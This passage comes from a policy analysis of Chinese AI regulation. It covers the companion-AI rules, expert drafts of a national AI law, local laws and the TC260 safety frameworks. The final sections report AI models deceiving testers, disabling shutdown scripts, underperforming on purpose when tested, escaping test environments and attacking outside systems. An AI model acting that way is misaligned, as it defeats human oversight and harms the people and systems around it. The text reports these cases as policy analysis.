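| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives for anyone under 18, and a guardian's consent for other companion services under 14 |
| Older people | No imitation of a user's relatives | Ban removed |
| Fines | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 where users' life or health suffers |

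The CAC gave way on the points critics had raised about training data and scope. The new consent rule may still be awkward to follow, because people tell a companion AI about their illnesses and private lives, and companies have to separate those passages from the rest of a conversation before training on it. The CAC also dropped the duty to have a human take over conversations. That duty would have required trained staff on call at all hours, which small companies could hardly have afforded, though nobody has shown that this was why the CAC dropped it.

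Ding's prediction about socialist values was mostly wrong. The draft told companies to use training data that conformed to those values and embodied "excellent" traditional Chinese culture. The ministries dropped the culture requirement but kept the one on values. Ding had reasoned from the softening of the accuracy clause in 2023, but that clause imposed a technical duty. The values clause is political, and the ministries had kept the political clauses in 2023.

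Elsewhere the ministries became stricter. Under the final text, a guardian's consent is no longer enough for a 16-year-old who wants a virtual boyfriend or girlfriend. Companies also may not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. The draft had no fines, but in the final text the CAC set them at the maximum that a 2021 State Council notice allows for departmental rules. Nothing in ChinAI's account of the debate pointed to these changes. That is unsurprising, since a compliance manager writes about costs, while the demand to protect children comes from parents, schools and the press.

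MLex's *China sets rules for companionship AI, balances oversight with innovation* (2026) stressed the balance between oversight and innovation, while lawyers at Han Kun, in a longer analysis of the spring's new AI rules (2026), saw the measures as one of several steps against the risk that human-like AI will manipulate people. In the same few weeks, ten ministries published procedures for the ethical review of AI research, MIIT issued a system of standards for humanoid robots, and the CAC put out draft rules on digital "virtual humans". The companion AI measures are now a close model for predicting the final version of those draft rules.

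### What consultation changes

Final texts were softer than their drafts in other years too. The ministries also eased the demands on companies in the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, although both date from the period in which Singer and Sheehan see control at its height. In an older example from Angela Zhang, the first draft of the E-Commerce Law had eight detailed articles on data protection, and legislators removed most of them after heavy lobbying. If drafts soften in every phase of the cycle, the cycle can't be the main reason, but it may still explain how much they soften. The 2023 changes almost all favoured companies, while in 2021, 2022 and 2026 the ministries added new burdens as well as relief.

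The clauses that the ministries soften are usually those that would cost companies a lot or that nobody knows how to carry out. In 2023 they replaced a guarantee of accurate data with a duty to make an effort, and in 2026 they replaced a requirement that a person step in to help users in danger with "necessary measures". They have also narrowed definitions that covered too many ordinary products. Readers of a new CAC draft can look for such clauses without knowing about the lobbying, and published criticism helps them do so.

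The rules on political content and the CAC's own regulatory tools barely changed in consultation. Both final texts kept the duty to file algorithms, and the final companion rules kept the draft's user thresholds for a security assessment. The CAC has not published the comments, so it is unknown whether anyone objected to these clauses. Critics may have stayed silent because they expected objections to fail.

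Fines are harder to predict. The ministries raised them in the final rules of 2021, removed the amounts in 2022 and 2023, and introduced them in 2026. Protection for particular groups has also both increased and decreased. The companion rules gave teenagers more protection, but the ban on imitating an older user's relatives disappeared, even though a service that imitates relatives could be useful for fraud.

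Scholars have already begun to criticise the final text. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in a journal of Sun Yat-sen University, still find the central definition unsatisfactory and propose replacing it with a general description followed by examples. They want separate duties for companies that serve users directly and those that only supply the technology, a distinction the CAC drew for deep synthesis in 2022. They would also consider users' mental condition, as well as their age, when deciding who needs special protection, and would require a risk test before launch. Of these proposals, the distinction between suppliers and service providers seems most likely to appear in a later rule, because the CAC has used it before and companies would benefit from it.

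## The expert drafts of a national AI law, 2023 to 2026

China still has no general law on AI, although the State Council announced work on one in mid-2023. While officials have worked on it out of public view, scholars have published complete draft laws, with numbered articles, regulators and fines. These drafts have no official force, but readers abroad sometimes mistake them for government work. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index of official documents, lists two of them among the government's documents. Critics' proposals for the chatbot rules could be compared with a final text within months, but the draft laws can so far be compared only with a few lines in the government's plans, one clause in another law, and some city and provincial bills.

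### The CASS model law

In June 2023 Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) reported that the State Council's plan for the year included preparing a draft AI law for review. The draft did not reach the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress that year, although Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) had said it would. The plan had used the phrase "prepare to submit" (预备提请), which the State Council applies to bills one step behind those it intends to submit within the year.

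The first complete draft came in August 2023 from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS). Zhou Hui, deputy director of its office for internet and information law, led the drafting as part of a CASS research project on AI ethics review and regulation. In their explanatory note, the drafters offered the text as a reference for legislative work, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a collection of short commentaries on it. No public record shows that the government commissioned the draft.

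The draft "Model Law 1.0" has 73 articles. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, arranged the English translation. The law's central device is a negative list, in which the government names the activities that need permission and leaves the rest open. China already uses this tool for foreign investment. A new National AI Office would draw up the list, weighing how important an AI product is to the economy and society and how much harm would follow if someone attacked or misused it.

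A company would need a permit before it began research on a listed product. To get one, it would have to be a Chinese legal entity with a Chinese citizen in charge, and have specialist safety staff, an ethics review system and an emergency plan. The office would check the papers within 10 working days and normally decide within 45 days. For an unlisted product, the company would only have to file some details within 10 working days of launch.

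Developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build products, would have extra duties whether or not they were on the list. They would have to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development. They would also have to publish a yearly social responsibility report and cut off customers who seriously broke the law. Humans would have to be able to intervene in or take over listed products at any time.

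Under the draft, the office would also run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under supervision with reduced liability, and would publish a list of minor offences that it would not punish. A developer or provider that neglected its legal duties would have to compensate anyone harmed by its AI product, unless it could prove it was not at fault. Fines for serious breaches could reach 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue. Ministries can't set fines that large in their own rules, so China would need a law to impose them.

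Two of the five commentators in the DigiChina forum thought the draft's success depended on the contents of the list, which the drafters had left open. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI wrote that the draft did not explain how officials would compile the list or how it would fit with the science ministry's ethics reviews. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology it was meant to spare.

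Shi also doubted that a National AI Office would end the rivalry between ministries, which Chinese writers compare to nine dragons governing the same water. The Personal Information Protection Law had already authorised the CAC to coordinate privacy regulation, but enforcement remained split among several agencies. A new office would therefore need clear powers of its own, and the law would have to limit those of existing agencies. The office may be the least realistic part of the draft, because the CAC, MIIT and other agencies would all have a say in a bill that took work away from them.

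Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, said the draft overlapped with data protection law, which could leave companies with several filings and assessments for one product. Qiheng Chen thought it divided responsibility between model developers and the companies that sell products better than the chatbot rules did. But Chen criticised it for treating open-source models like any others, although some come from researchers who lack the resources for constant compliance work. Johanna Costigan was the most favourable, and expected more transparency, "if not to the people, then at least to the party-state".

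The team has revised the text several times. Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) dates the first revision to September 7, 2023. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that version 2.0, of April 2024, kept the negative list. According to Global Times, that version also added rules on intellectual property in training data and AI output. MLex reports that the drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company. Some of them were government advisers on AI legislation, a sign that the team had access to officials.

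In June 2025 Zhou, Cao and colleagues published *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, which has 30 named authors. They kept the permit and filing requirements but added tax incentives for small companies, encouragement for open-source work, whistleblower protection, and a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI output. Successive versions have become friendlier to industry, and the drafters have dealt with Chen's complaint about open source.

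### The scholars' proposal of 2024

A second group published a rival text, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), in March 2024. Its seven members came from six universities and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. They included Zhang Linghan, the law professor who also explained the chatbot rules to the public, and Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at CAICT. According to Global Times, Zhang Linghan was one of only two Chinese experts on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Despite the group's standing, the translators at CSET overstated the text's status when they introduced it as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law".

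The seven authors wanted no new agency or general system of permits. Instead they proposed a category of "critical AI", which mainly covered AI used in critical infrastructure, AI with a significant effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a threshold of computing power, size and use that regulators would set. Companies in this category would have to register, appoint a person responsible for safety, assess risks at least once a year, prepare an emergency plan and report mergers.

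A separate article covers general-purpose AI, defined loosely as AI that has broad cognitive abilities and can be used in many fields. Its developers would have to use value alignment (training a model to act in line with human values) and other techniques to make it safe, assess it regularly, and report the results to regulators.

| Subject | CASS model law 1.0, August 2023 | Scholars' proposal, March 2024 |
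|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New National AI Office | Existing ministries, with a coordination mechanism |
| Permits | For everything on the negative list, research included | Only where another law or regulation requires one |
| Foundation models | Outside supervisory body and yearly public report | "Critical AI" above a threshold |
| Research | Covered | Exempt |
| Open-source models | No special treatment | Exempt if free |
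| Liability for harm | Fault presumed once a company has neglected its duties | Fault presumed only for critical AI |
| Copyrighted training data | No exception | Use without permission or payment, within limits, if the source is named |
| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |

The proposal is easier on developers in nearly every row. Its weakest point is that it exempts free and open-source AI from the entire law. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies release many of their strongest models for anyone to download, so the duties on powerful models might not apply to some of the models they were written for. The drafters may not have settled this among themselves. Another article excuses open-source foundation models from sharing liability with the companies that build on them, which would be unnecessary if the law did not apply to free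 models.

The two groups were on good terms. A few months after the second text came out, a Beihang University journal published *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a discussion by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, with contributors from both groups. The editors wrote that most scholars now favoured speeding up work on an AI law but disagreed about its aims, structure and rules.

### What the official plans say

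The government moved more slowly than the scholars. The State Council's 2024 legislative plan repeated the previous year's entry, "prepare to submit" a draft AI law. The legislature's five-year plan, published in September 2023, mentioned the healthy development of AI only as a subject on which the legislature might schedule bills at a suitable time, and did not name an AI law.

The State Council dropped the AI law from its legislative plan in 2025. The annex to that year's plan, *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025), names 16 bills to submit and 25 more to prepare, and none of them is an AI law. The plan itself kept a general phrase about legislation for the healthy development of AI. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025) did not list an AI law among the economic bills the committee meant to pass either. *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025), by the Chinese policy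 consultancy Trivium China, concluded that the law had not become a higher priority. A month later, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law*, Legal Daily ran a front-page report on deputies to the legislature who wanted an AI law.

In 2025 the legislature passed a single article on AI, as part of an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that dealt mostly with penalties. The amendment had its first reading in September. Before the second reading in October, the legislature's staff added the AI article in response to comments, as Huanqiu and CGTN's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) reported. The article commits the state to supporting basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, building infrastructure, improving ethical norms, monitoring and assessing risks, and strengthening safety supervision. The amendment passed that month and took effect on January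 1, 2026.

The clause puts no duty on any company, but a sentence about strengthening AI safety supervision could give ministries the legal basis to create duties themselves. If so, it has made a general law slightly less urgent for them.

In 2026 official statements became more favourable to AI legislation. In March the legislature promised more research on the subject in its work report. Global Times (2026) reported that Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, had told its Chinese edition that legislating on AI was a problem for the whole world and had to balance regulation with support. The justice minister, He Rong, also promised faster research, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). The State Council's plan, published on May 11, called for faster progress on "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation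 on 2026 agenda* (2026) notes that the plan also calls for separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, cybersecurity, supply chains and major uses of AI.

The NPC Standing Committee published its legislative plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), on the same day. The plan dates from December 2025, and the committee's leaders amended it in April. As quoted in Legal Daily, it calls for the "relevant parties" to press on with researching and drafting projects on the healthy development of AI and similar subjects, which the legislature will schedule for deliberation as circumstances allow (视情安排审议).

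The last phrase commits the legislature to very little. The project is in the preparatory group, below the bills scheduled for review, and has no month attached, so the legislature could keep to its plan without discussing AI that year. The plan also refers to projects on a subject rather than an "AI law", so the result could be one law, several, or amendments like the one in 2025.

The latest official statement came on November 3, 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, said at a press conference that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and build the main framework of a body of AI law, according to Caixin. Wang also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, along with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin noted that China still had no unified national AI law.

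"Basic" is a stronger word than the May plan used, since it suggests a law on which the others rest. The statement also matters because it came from the economic planners, who have coordinated AI policy since 2023. But Wang gave no date and did not say who was writing the text. The 2025 annex named a responsible ministry for each of its 16 bills. An AI bill listed with a ministry in this way would be better evidence of progress than any of the statements so far.

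### Zhejiang University's drafts

Renewed official interest led to another expert draft, which four bodies at or linked to Zhejiang University in Hangzhou published around October 1, 2026. It has eight chapters and 99 articles. According to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), the team worked on it for nearly six months, revised it five times and cut it down from 174 articles. The team visited more than 20 AI companies in Hangzhou as well as leading internet companies, and exchanged views with ministries, which the newspaper does not name. During the same period, it was also doing research for two Hangzhou city bills, one on the AI industry and one on innovation.

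According to Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, the draft is based on the principle that danger comes less from a powerful machine than from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgement is, and what task people give it. The draft grades all three.

- **Capability** has four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously. It depends on how independently the system works, which tools it may use, and whether it can change things in the digital or physical world.
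- **Cognitive maturity** also has four levels. It covers accuracy, how well the system's confidence matches its results, whether it notices unusual inputs, and whether a human can take over.
- **Task impact** has three levels. Tasks that affect life, liberty, jobs, education, major property, courts or public safety count as high-impact unless shown otherwise.

Assessors would judge one version of a system, for one use, in one setting, and would have to repeat the assessment when any of these changed. Sun gave the example of a program that can carry out a long series of actions but can't reliably recognise when something is wrong. It would be unfit for work on which someone's safety depends, whatever category it belonged to on a fixed list. But it might still do simpler work, so regulators would not have to ban it. Some uses would be forbidden at every level.

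This is more precise than a negative list and probably harder to administer. Sun said the team still had to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how the results would fit with existing liability rules. Those are the main things a regulator would need to know. Caixin, drawing on interviews with scholars, reports that the drafters also tried to address companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many approvals before launch and the burden on small firms.

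Version 2.0 followed five weeks later, on November 7, and deals with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Yang (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, explains it with examples from Li Wenlong, one of the drafters. Asking an agent to compare two restaurants' prices, for instance, would not authorize it to order a meal. Users could limit an agent's task, budget and time, and could stop it at any point. Steps that are hard to undo, such as transferring money or deleting important data, would need either human confirmation or limits that the user had set beforehand.

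The drafters separate three kinds of permission. A user may let an agent perform a task without giving it the legal power to make contracts in the user's name, and neither permission gives the agent a right to access another company's platform. A platform that already lets its own or other agents use an interface would have to publish the conditions for using it and could not refuse an agent just because it belongs to a rival. A platform without such an interface would not have to create one.

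Each company would be liable for the part it controls, according to its fault and how far it caused the damage. The company that deals directly with the user would have to accept the complaint even if the error lay in another company's model. Whoever held the relevant records would normally have 15 working days to respond to a request for them. An agent would not become a legal person. Most of these rules extend ordinary contract and liability law to new facts, so they would be easier to adopt than the grading system of version 1.0, and courts could reach some of the same results without a new statute.

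### Legislate now or wait

Several scholars inside the system think that a unified law should wait. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS law institute, told Legal Daily in July 2026 that China should first regulate particular fields, respond quickly to concrete problems, and write a single AI law when conditions are ripe. Zhi argued that AI is used in such different industries that a general law risks becoming a set of empty principles, and that court cases and local laws will provide experience for writing a better one. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) described the same sequence to foreign readers as China's approach.

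Zhi's three conditions are that legislators understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the current rules work in practice. Understanding is a matter of degree, so officials could declare the conditions met in any year or never. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years include clearer rules on training data and liability, and moving algorithm filing and security assessment from ministry rules into higher-ranking legislation. China could therefore adopt much of the substance of a general AI law without passing one.

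The main argument for passing a law sooner is that existing rules have gaps and overlaps. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, argues that norms scattered across many fields leave some things unregulated and regulate others twice, and that a dedicated law should make trust its main purpose. Wang also works at the CASS law institute, so CASS alone has produced a draft law, an argument for passing one and an argument for waiting. Beijing News reported in November 2026 that Yu Fei, a vice-president of the China University of Political Science and Law, told a seminar in Beijing that scattered rules, inconsistent standards and unclear liability raise companies' costs, and that systematic legislation would give them certainty.

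Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, who was interviewed alongside Zhi, proposed something in between. Dai wants the law to set a framework that establishes which values and interests everyone in the industry must consider, and who decides which questions by what procedure. Such a law could be short. If officials choose this model, the expert drafts will be a poor guide to the text, since most of their detail would end up in later regulations.

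The government has so far acted as Zhi recommends, though not necessarily because of Zhi's advice. The index of Chinese policy mentioned earlier lists 30 official documents from July 2023 to October 2026, including rules on facial recognition, AI weather services, labels and companion AI. Each one solves a problem that might otherwise have pushed a general law forward, but also adds to the separate rules that supporters of a general law complain about.

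### Local laws as trial runs

Cities and provinces are making their own AI laws without waiting for a national one. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first in 2022. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in Outlook, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, surveys a second wave of local bills in 2026. By mid-October a bill in Guangzhou was about to have its third reading. Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had started first readings, and Guangdong province and Hangzhou had finished public consultation.

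All the bills are called "promotion" laws, and much of their content supports industry, for example with public data, computing power, investment funds and help for one-person companies. But they regulate more than the laws of 2022 did. They gather the national requirements on safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and labels into one text. They also keep Shenzhen and Shanghai's approach of assessing high-risk uses in advance and mostly checking the others afterwards. The Nanjing and Hangzhou bills would allow limited trials of new products whose risks are uncertain.

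Some provisions go beyond national rules. In Jiangsu, people affected by an algorithm's decision in medicine, finance, justice or public administration could demand an understandable explanation. Hangzhou would act against employers who use AI as a pretext for dismissing staff or avoiding their duties under labour law, and its text has a chapter on open-source development.

Zhang Linghan, who worked on the 2024 proposal, told Outlook that the local laws were exploring the way for national legislation. Her colleague Wen Yuheng thinks the similarities between them already show some agreement on how to regulate. But the scholars and officials whom Outlook interviewed said that only national law can settle who is liable when AI causes harm, what rights citizens have, and how to govern across regions. The expert drafts spend many of their articles on these questions, so the local laws will not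 test those articles. And since local governments compete for AI companies, their bills probably put more weight on promoting AI than a national law would.

### What the drafts have influenced

No one has shown that any provision of a national rule came from one of these drafts. The official statements on the law mention neither a negative list nor a National AI Office. The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law shares subjects with the drafts, such as research, infrastructure, ethics and risk monitoring, but the State Council's 2017 AI plan already covered them all.

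If an official draft appears, any resemblance to the scholars' drafts will be weak evidence of their influence, because the scholars borrowed heavily from existing law. The CASS team took its filing procedure, including the limit of 10 working days, from the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. Its independent body of outsiders and its yearly report for foundation models copy duties that the Personal Information Protection Law had placed on the largest platforms. The 2024 group's clause on training data repeats the softened wording of the chatbot rules, and its "critical AI" follows the Cybersecurity Law's treatment of critical infrastructure. Officials who started from the same laws could easily write similar articles without reading either draft.

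When the AI model law came out, Graham Webster of DigiChina recalled the precedent of China's privacy law. In the early 2000s a government office asked CASS scholars to work on such a law, and they finished a draft in 2005. The project then stalled for years, and little of their text survived into the law of 2021 because technology and law had changed too much in between. Those scholars were working at the government's request, and the public record shows no such request for any of the AI drafts. Frequent revision may keep the AI drafts from becoming as outdated, but each revision also changes the text on which a forecaster would base a prediction.

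The drafters may have influenced officials more through direct contact than through their published drafts. Some advise the government on AI legislation, one works for the industry ministry's think tank, and the Zhejiang team talked to ministries while writing its draft. Outsiders don't know what the drafters said or whether officials agreed.

The closest thing to a visible trace of the expert drafts is in a Hangzhou bill. Dong Yulan, a city official who works on AI, told Outlook that the level of supervision under the bill would depend on the use, the system's level of intelligence and a prior risk assessment. This is close to Sun Xiaoxia's matching of task, cognition and capability, and Sun's university was doing research for the bill while it wrote its national draft. The idea may have passed in either direction between the scholars and the city, and grading AI by risk was already common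 in Chinese and foreign proposals.

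## Expert warnings about extreme risks and the official safety frameworks

In the late 2010s a few Chinese scientists began to worry about extreme risks from AI, such as help with building weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks, or systems that escape human control. The CAC had other priorities, and TC260 later designed its chatbot tests mainly to catch forbidden content. Official texts gradually took up the extreme risks, and by September 2026 TC260 had published three versions of a safety framework that covers them. The experts' concerns clearly appear in these texts, but it is harder to tell whether the experts' warnings are the reason, or whether the concerns will lead to any obligations for companies.

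### The science ministry's committee

The science ministry, MOST, was the first to give these experts an official platform. In 2019 its expert committee on AI governance, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua, published eight principles for responsible AI, including that AI should be safe and controllable and that rules should adapt quickly as the technology changes ("agile governance"). In 2021 the committee issued ethical norms that asked developers to ensure AI always stays under human control. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, consider this the first significant appearance of the scientists' worry in Chinese policy.

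Some of the wording reappeared in later documents. Sheehan notes that the ministry's early principles influenced the Global AI Governance Initiative, the programme for international AI rules that China announced in October 2023. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists agile governance among its own principles and repeats the 2021 demand about human control almost word for word. But nobody in the government would oppose such phrases, and Xi had already asked for "controllable" AI in 2018, so the committee may only have been passing on the leadership's vocabulary.

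MOST also wanted compulsory ethics reviews for sensitive research, and in 2023 it and nine other bodies issued general measures on them. The measures required institutions working in sensitive fields to set up ethics committees. A short list of projects also needed a second review by outside experts, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people's safety or health is at stake. MIIT took over the lead from MOST on separate procedures for AI, which ten ministries published in spring 2026.

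Ethics review is relevant to extreme risks because it applies to research. The chatbot rules exempt models that a company has not offered to the public, so an ethics committee may be the only body with a legal duty to examine a dangerous model during development. However, the committee usually belongs to the institution proposing the research, and its members may not know how to test for dangerous abilities.

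### The advocates

Four people appear most often in these warnings. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Xi has praised his scientific work in a public letter. Yao is a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

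Xue Lan, who works on policy and advises the State Council, signed two of the first three statements from the dialogues. He also co-wrote a 2024 article in the journal Science that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI. In the same year he led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, heads a centre for international security at Tsinghua and led work on a set of AI principles in 2019. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on the science ministry's committee. In 2023 he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and he has warned the UN Security Council about that risk. He now directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which tests Chinese models.

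The group's best-known proposals are international, calling for joint research, agreement on "red lines" that AI must not cross, and cooperation between governments. They are harder to compare with official texts than the expert drafts of a national AI law, a few of which contain specific duties for developers of powerful models. But the advocates had access to places that most law professors did not. China attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and signed a declaration that mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. This was a vague Chinese government commitment on extreme risk, made ten months before TC260 published its first framework.

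### The making of CnAISDA

At the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety. Some of the Chinese advocates wanted one too. In June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea. A month later the party's Central Committee, in its main decision on economic and social reform, called for a system to supervise AI safety, which it listed alongside public safety problems such as pandemics. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, so the leaders may not have had extreme risks in mind. But a senior official in Jiangsu province called for research on "frontier safety technology" in a follow-up article in People's Daily.

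The more immediate pressure came from abroad. According to Sheehan, the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes for that November, and China did not want to be left out. Foreign contacts told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. The advocates used this to press the government.

For the rest of the summer and autumn, agencies competed to control the new body. Would-be institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some claimed on their websites to represent China. Zeng Yi had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide of a similar network at the United Nations.

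In the end the government chose an association of existing organisations, CnAISDA. Its members include Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, the Shanghai Qizhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two research bodies under MIIT, CAICT and CCID. Singer and colleagues point out that this spared the government from choosing one organisation over the others. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes as networks.

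CnAISDA first appeared publicly in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Fu Ying described it there, and in a newspaper article, as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. In the article she also defended open-source AI against the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing powerful models for anyone to download could be catastrophic. She granted that open models are easier to misuse but argued that outsiders can find their faults more easily. Her view of safety on this point matched the national interest, since Chinese companies lead the world in open models.

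The English and Chinese versions of the association's launch document differ slightly. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version proposes only early warnings about them. Setting a threshold involves the hard part, which is deciding in advance how capable is too capable. The association's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

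### What the association can and cannot do

When Singer and colleagues published their study in June 2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA is not formally part of the government, although Sheehan has heard that it comes under the NDRC. It has no known power to demand access to a model or delay a release.

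Several members, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, do test models themselves. Their evaluations have checked, for example, whether models produce content harmful to China's image and whether they explain how to make dangerous chemicals. The quality of this work is not always clear. CCID's role is puzzling, since it mostly promotes industry. It may be there to provide office support, or to argue for development among people who worry about safety.

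The association's main effect was probably to raise the standing of its members and leading figures. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their account, call its creation a significant victory for the advocates. They also think the government backed it mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. Both can be true, but the timing supports the second more, because the advocates succeeded only when a foreign invitation was at stake.

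Companies went through a similar process. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed later. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the body in which CAICT had worked on recommendation algorithms, then produced a Chinese version, which seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlighted these commitments, according to China Daily. But at the end of 2025, none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institution rather than a company, had released one in July 2025 with help from Concordia AI.

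### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has published its framework every September since 2024, during the CAC's national cybersecurity week. The stated purpose of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative and build agreement among governments, companies and researchers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares it to a toolbox. Version 1.0 sorted the risks, suggested a response to each, and left the details to later rules. The second version, published in September 2025, kept this structure and filled in much of the detail.

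| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future possibility that AI will gather resources, copy itself and try to take control from people | First item in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, which says that people must keep the final decision |
| Response to loss of control | General calls for human oversight | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
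| Weapons | Misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Same risk, with a warning about terrorists and extremists and advice to keep sensitive data out of training |
| Cyberattacks | People use AI to automate attacks | Still a form of misuse by people |
| Open models | Hardly discussed | Flaws spread to products built on them, and criminals can train malicious models more easily |
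| Grading of risks | None | By the system's level of intelligence, its use and its scale |

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call the passage on weapons perhaps the most detailed Chinese acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably brings in dangerous knowledge. They are less impressed by the framework's response to the risks of open models, which amounts to a recommendation to assess them better. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote one of the expert explanations of version 2.0, thought the discussion of extreme risks was one of its most important changes. But the framework lists these risks among nearly thirty others without ranking them by importance.

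Hangzhou could have taken the grading scheme from TC260 rather than from Zhejiang University's researchers, since its AI bill also relies on a system's level of intelligence and its use.

The CAC guided the work on version 2.0, which TC260 released together with the national computer emergency response centre, part of the CAC. The acknowledgements name universities, companies including Alibaba and Huawei, and the main technical institutes close to the government. There are so many contributors that outsiders cannot tell who wrote the passages on extreme risk. The CnAISDA members that test models are plausible authors, but so are the CAC's own cybersecurity engineers.

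### Version 3.0

TC260 published the third version of its AI safety governance framework on September 14, 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the bodies that helped prepare it. Wen Yuheng, the law scholar who also commented on the local AI laws, told state television that the main change was its attention to AI agents. Wen said that since the end of 2025 models had gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so what they do online can now cause harm in the physical world. The framework's list of risks has separate sections on agents and robots, and an appendix sets out how to manage the risks of agents. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) also focused mainly on agents.

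The new text is much more specific about loss of control. It warns that a model may break rules to finish a task, give itself access to systems, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others performed worse on purpose when they noticed they were being tested. In other cases, models broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and got into real systems outside it.

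The last example probably refers to an incident in summer 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. TC260 published a description of such cases within about two months. The scientists had supplied the category of "loss of control" years earlier, but the evidence for it came from foreign incidents and experiments. A forecaster would have learned more about the wording of version 3.0 from that summer's news and foreign safety research than from the advocates' joint statements.

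The frameworks' treatment of cyberattacks changed in a similar way. The first two versions covered people using AI to attack computer systems. Version 3.0 adds the possibility that an agent with a legitimate task forms the intention to attack by itself, which could cause a large incident without warning. The preface says that AI is showing signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether it develops faster than they can foresee or control. The general principles also call for research on common guidelines for catastrophic risks, but the same passage describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

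### From the framework to standards

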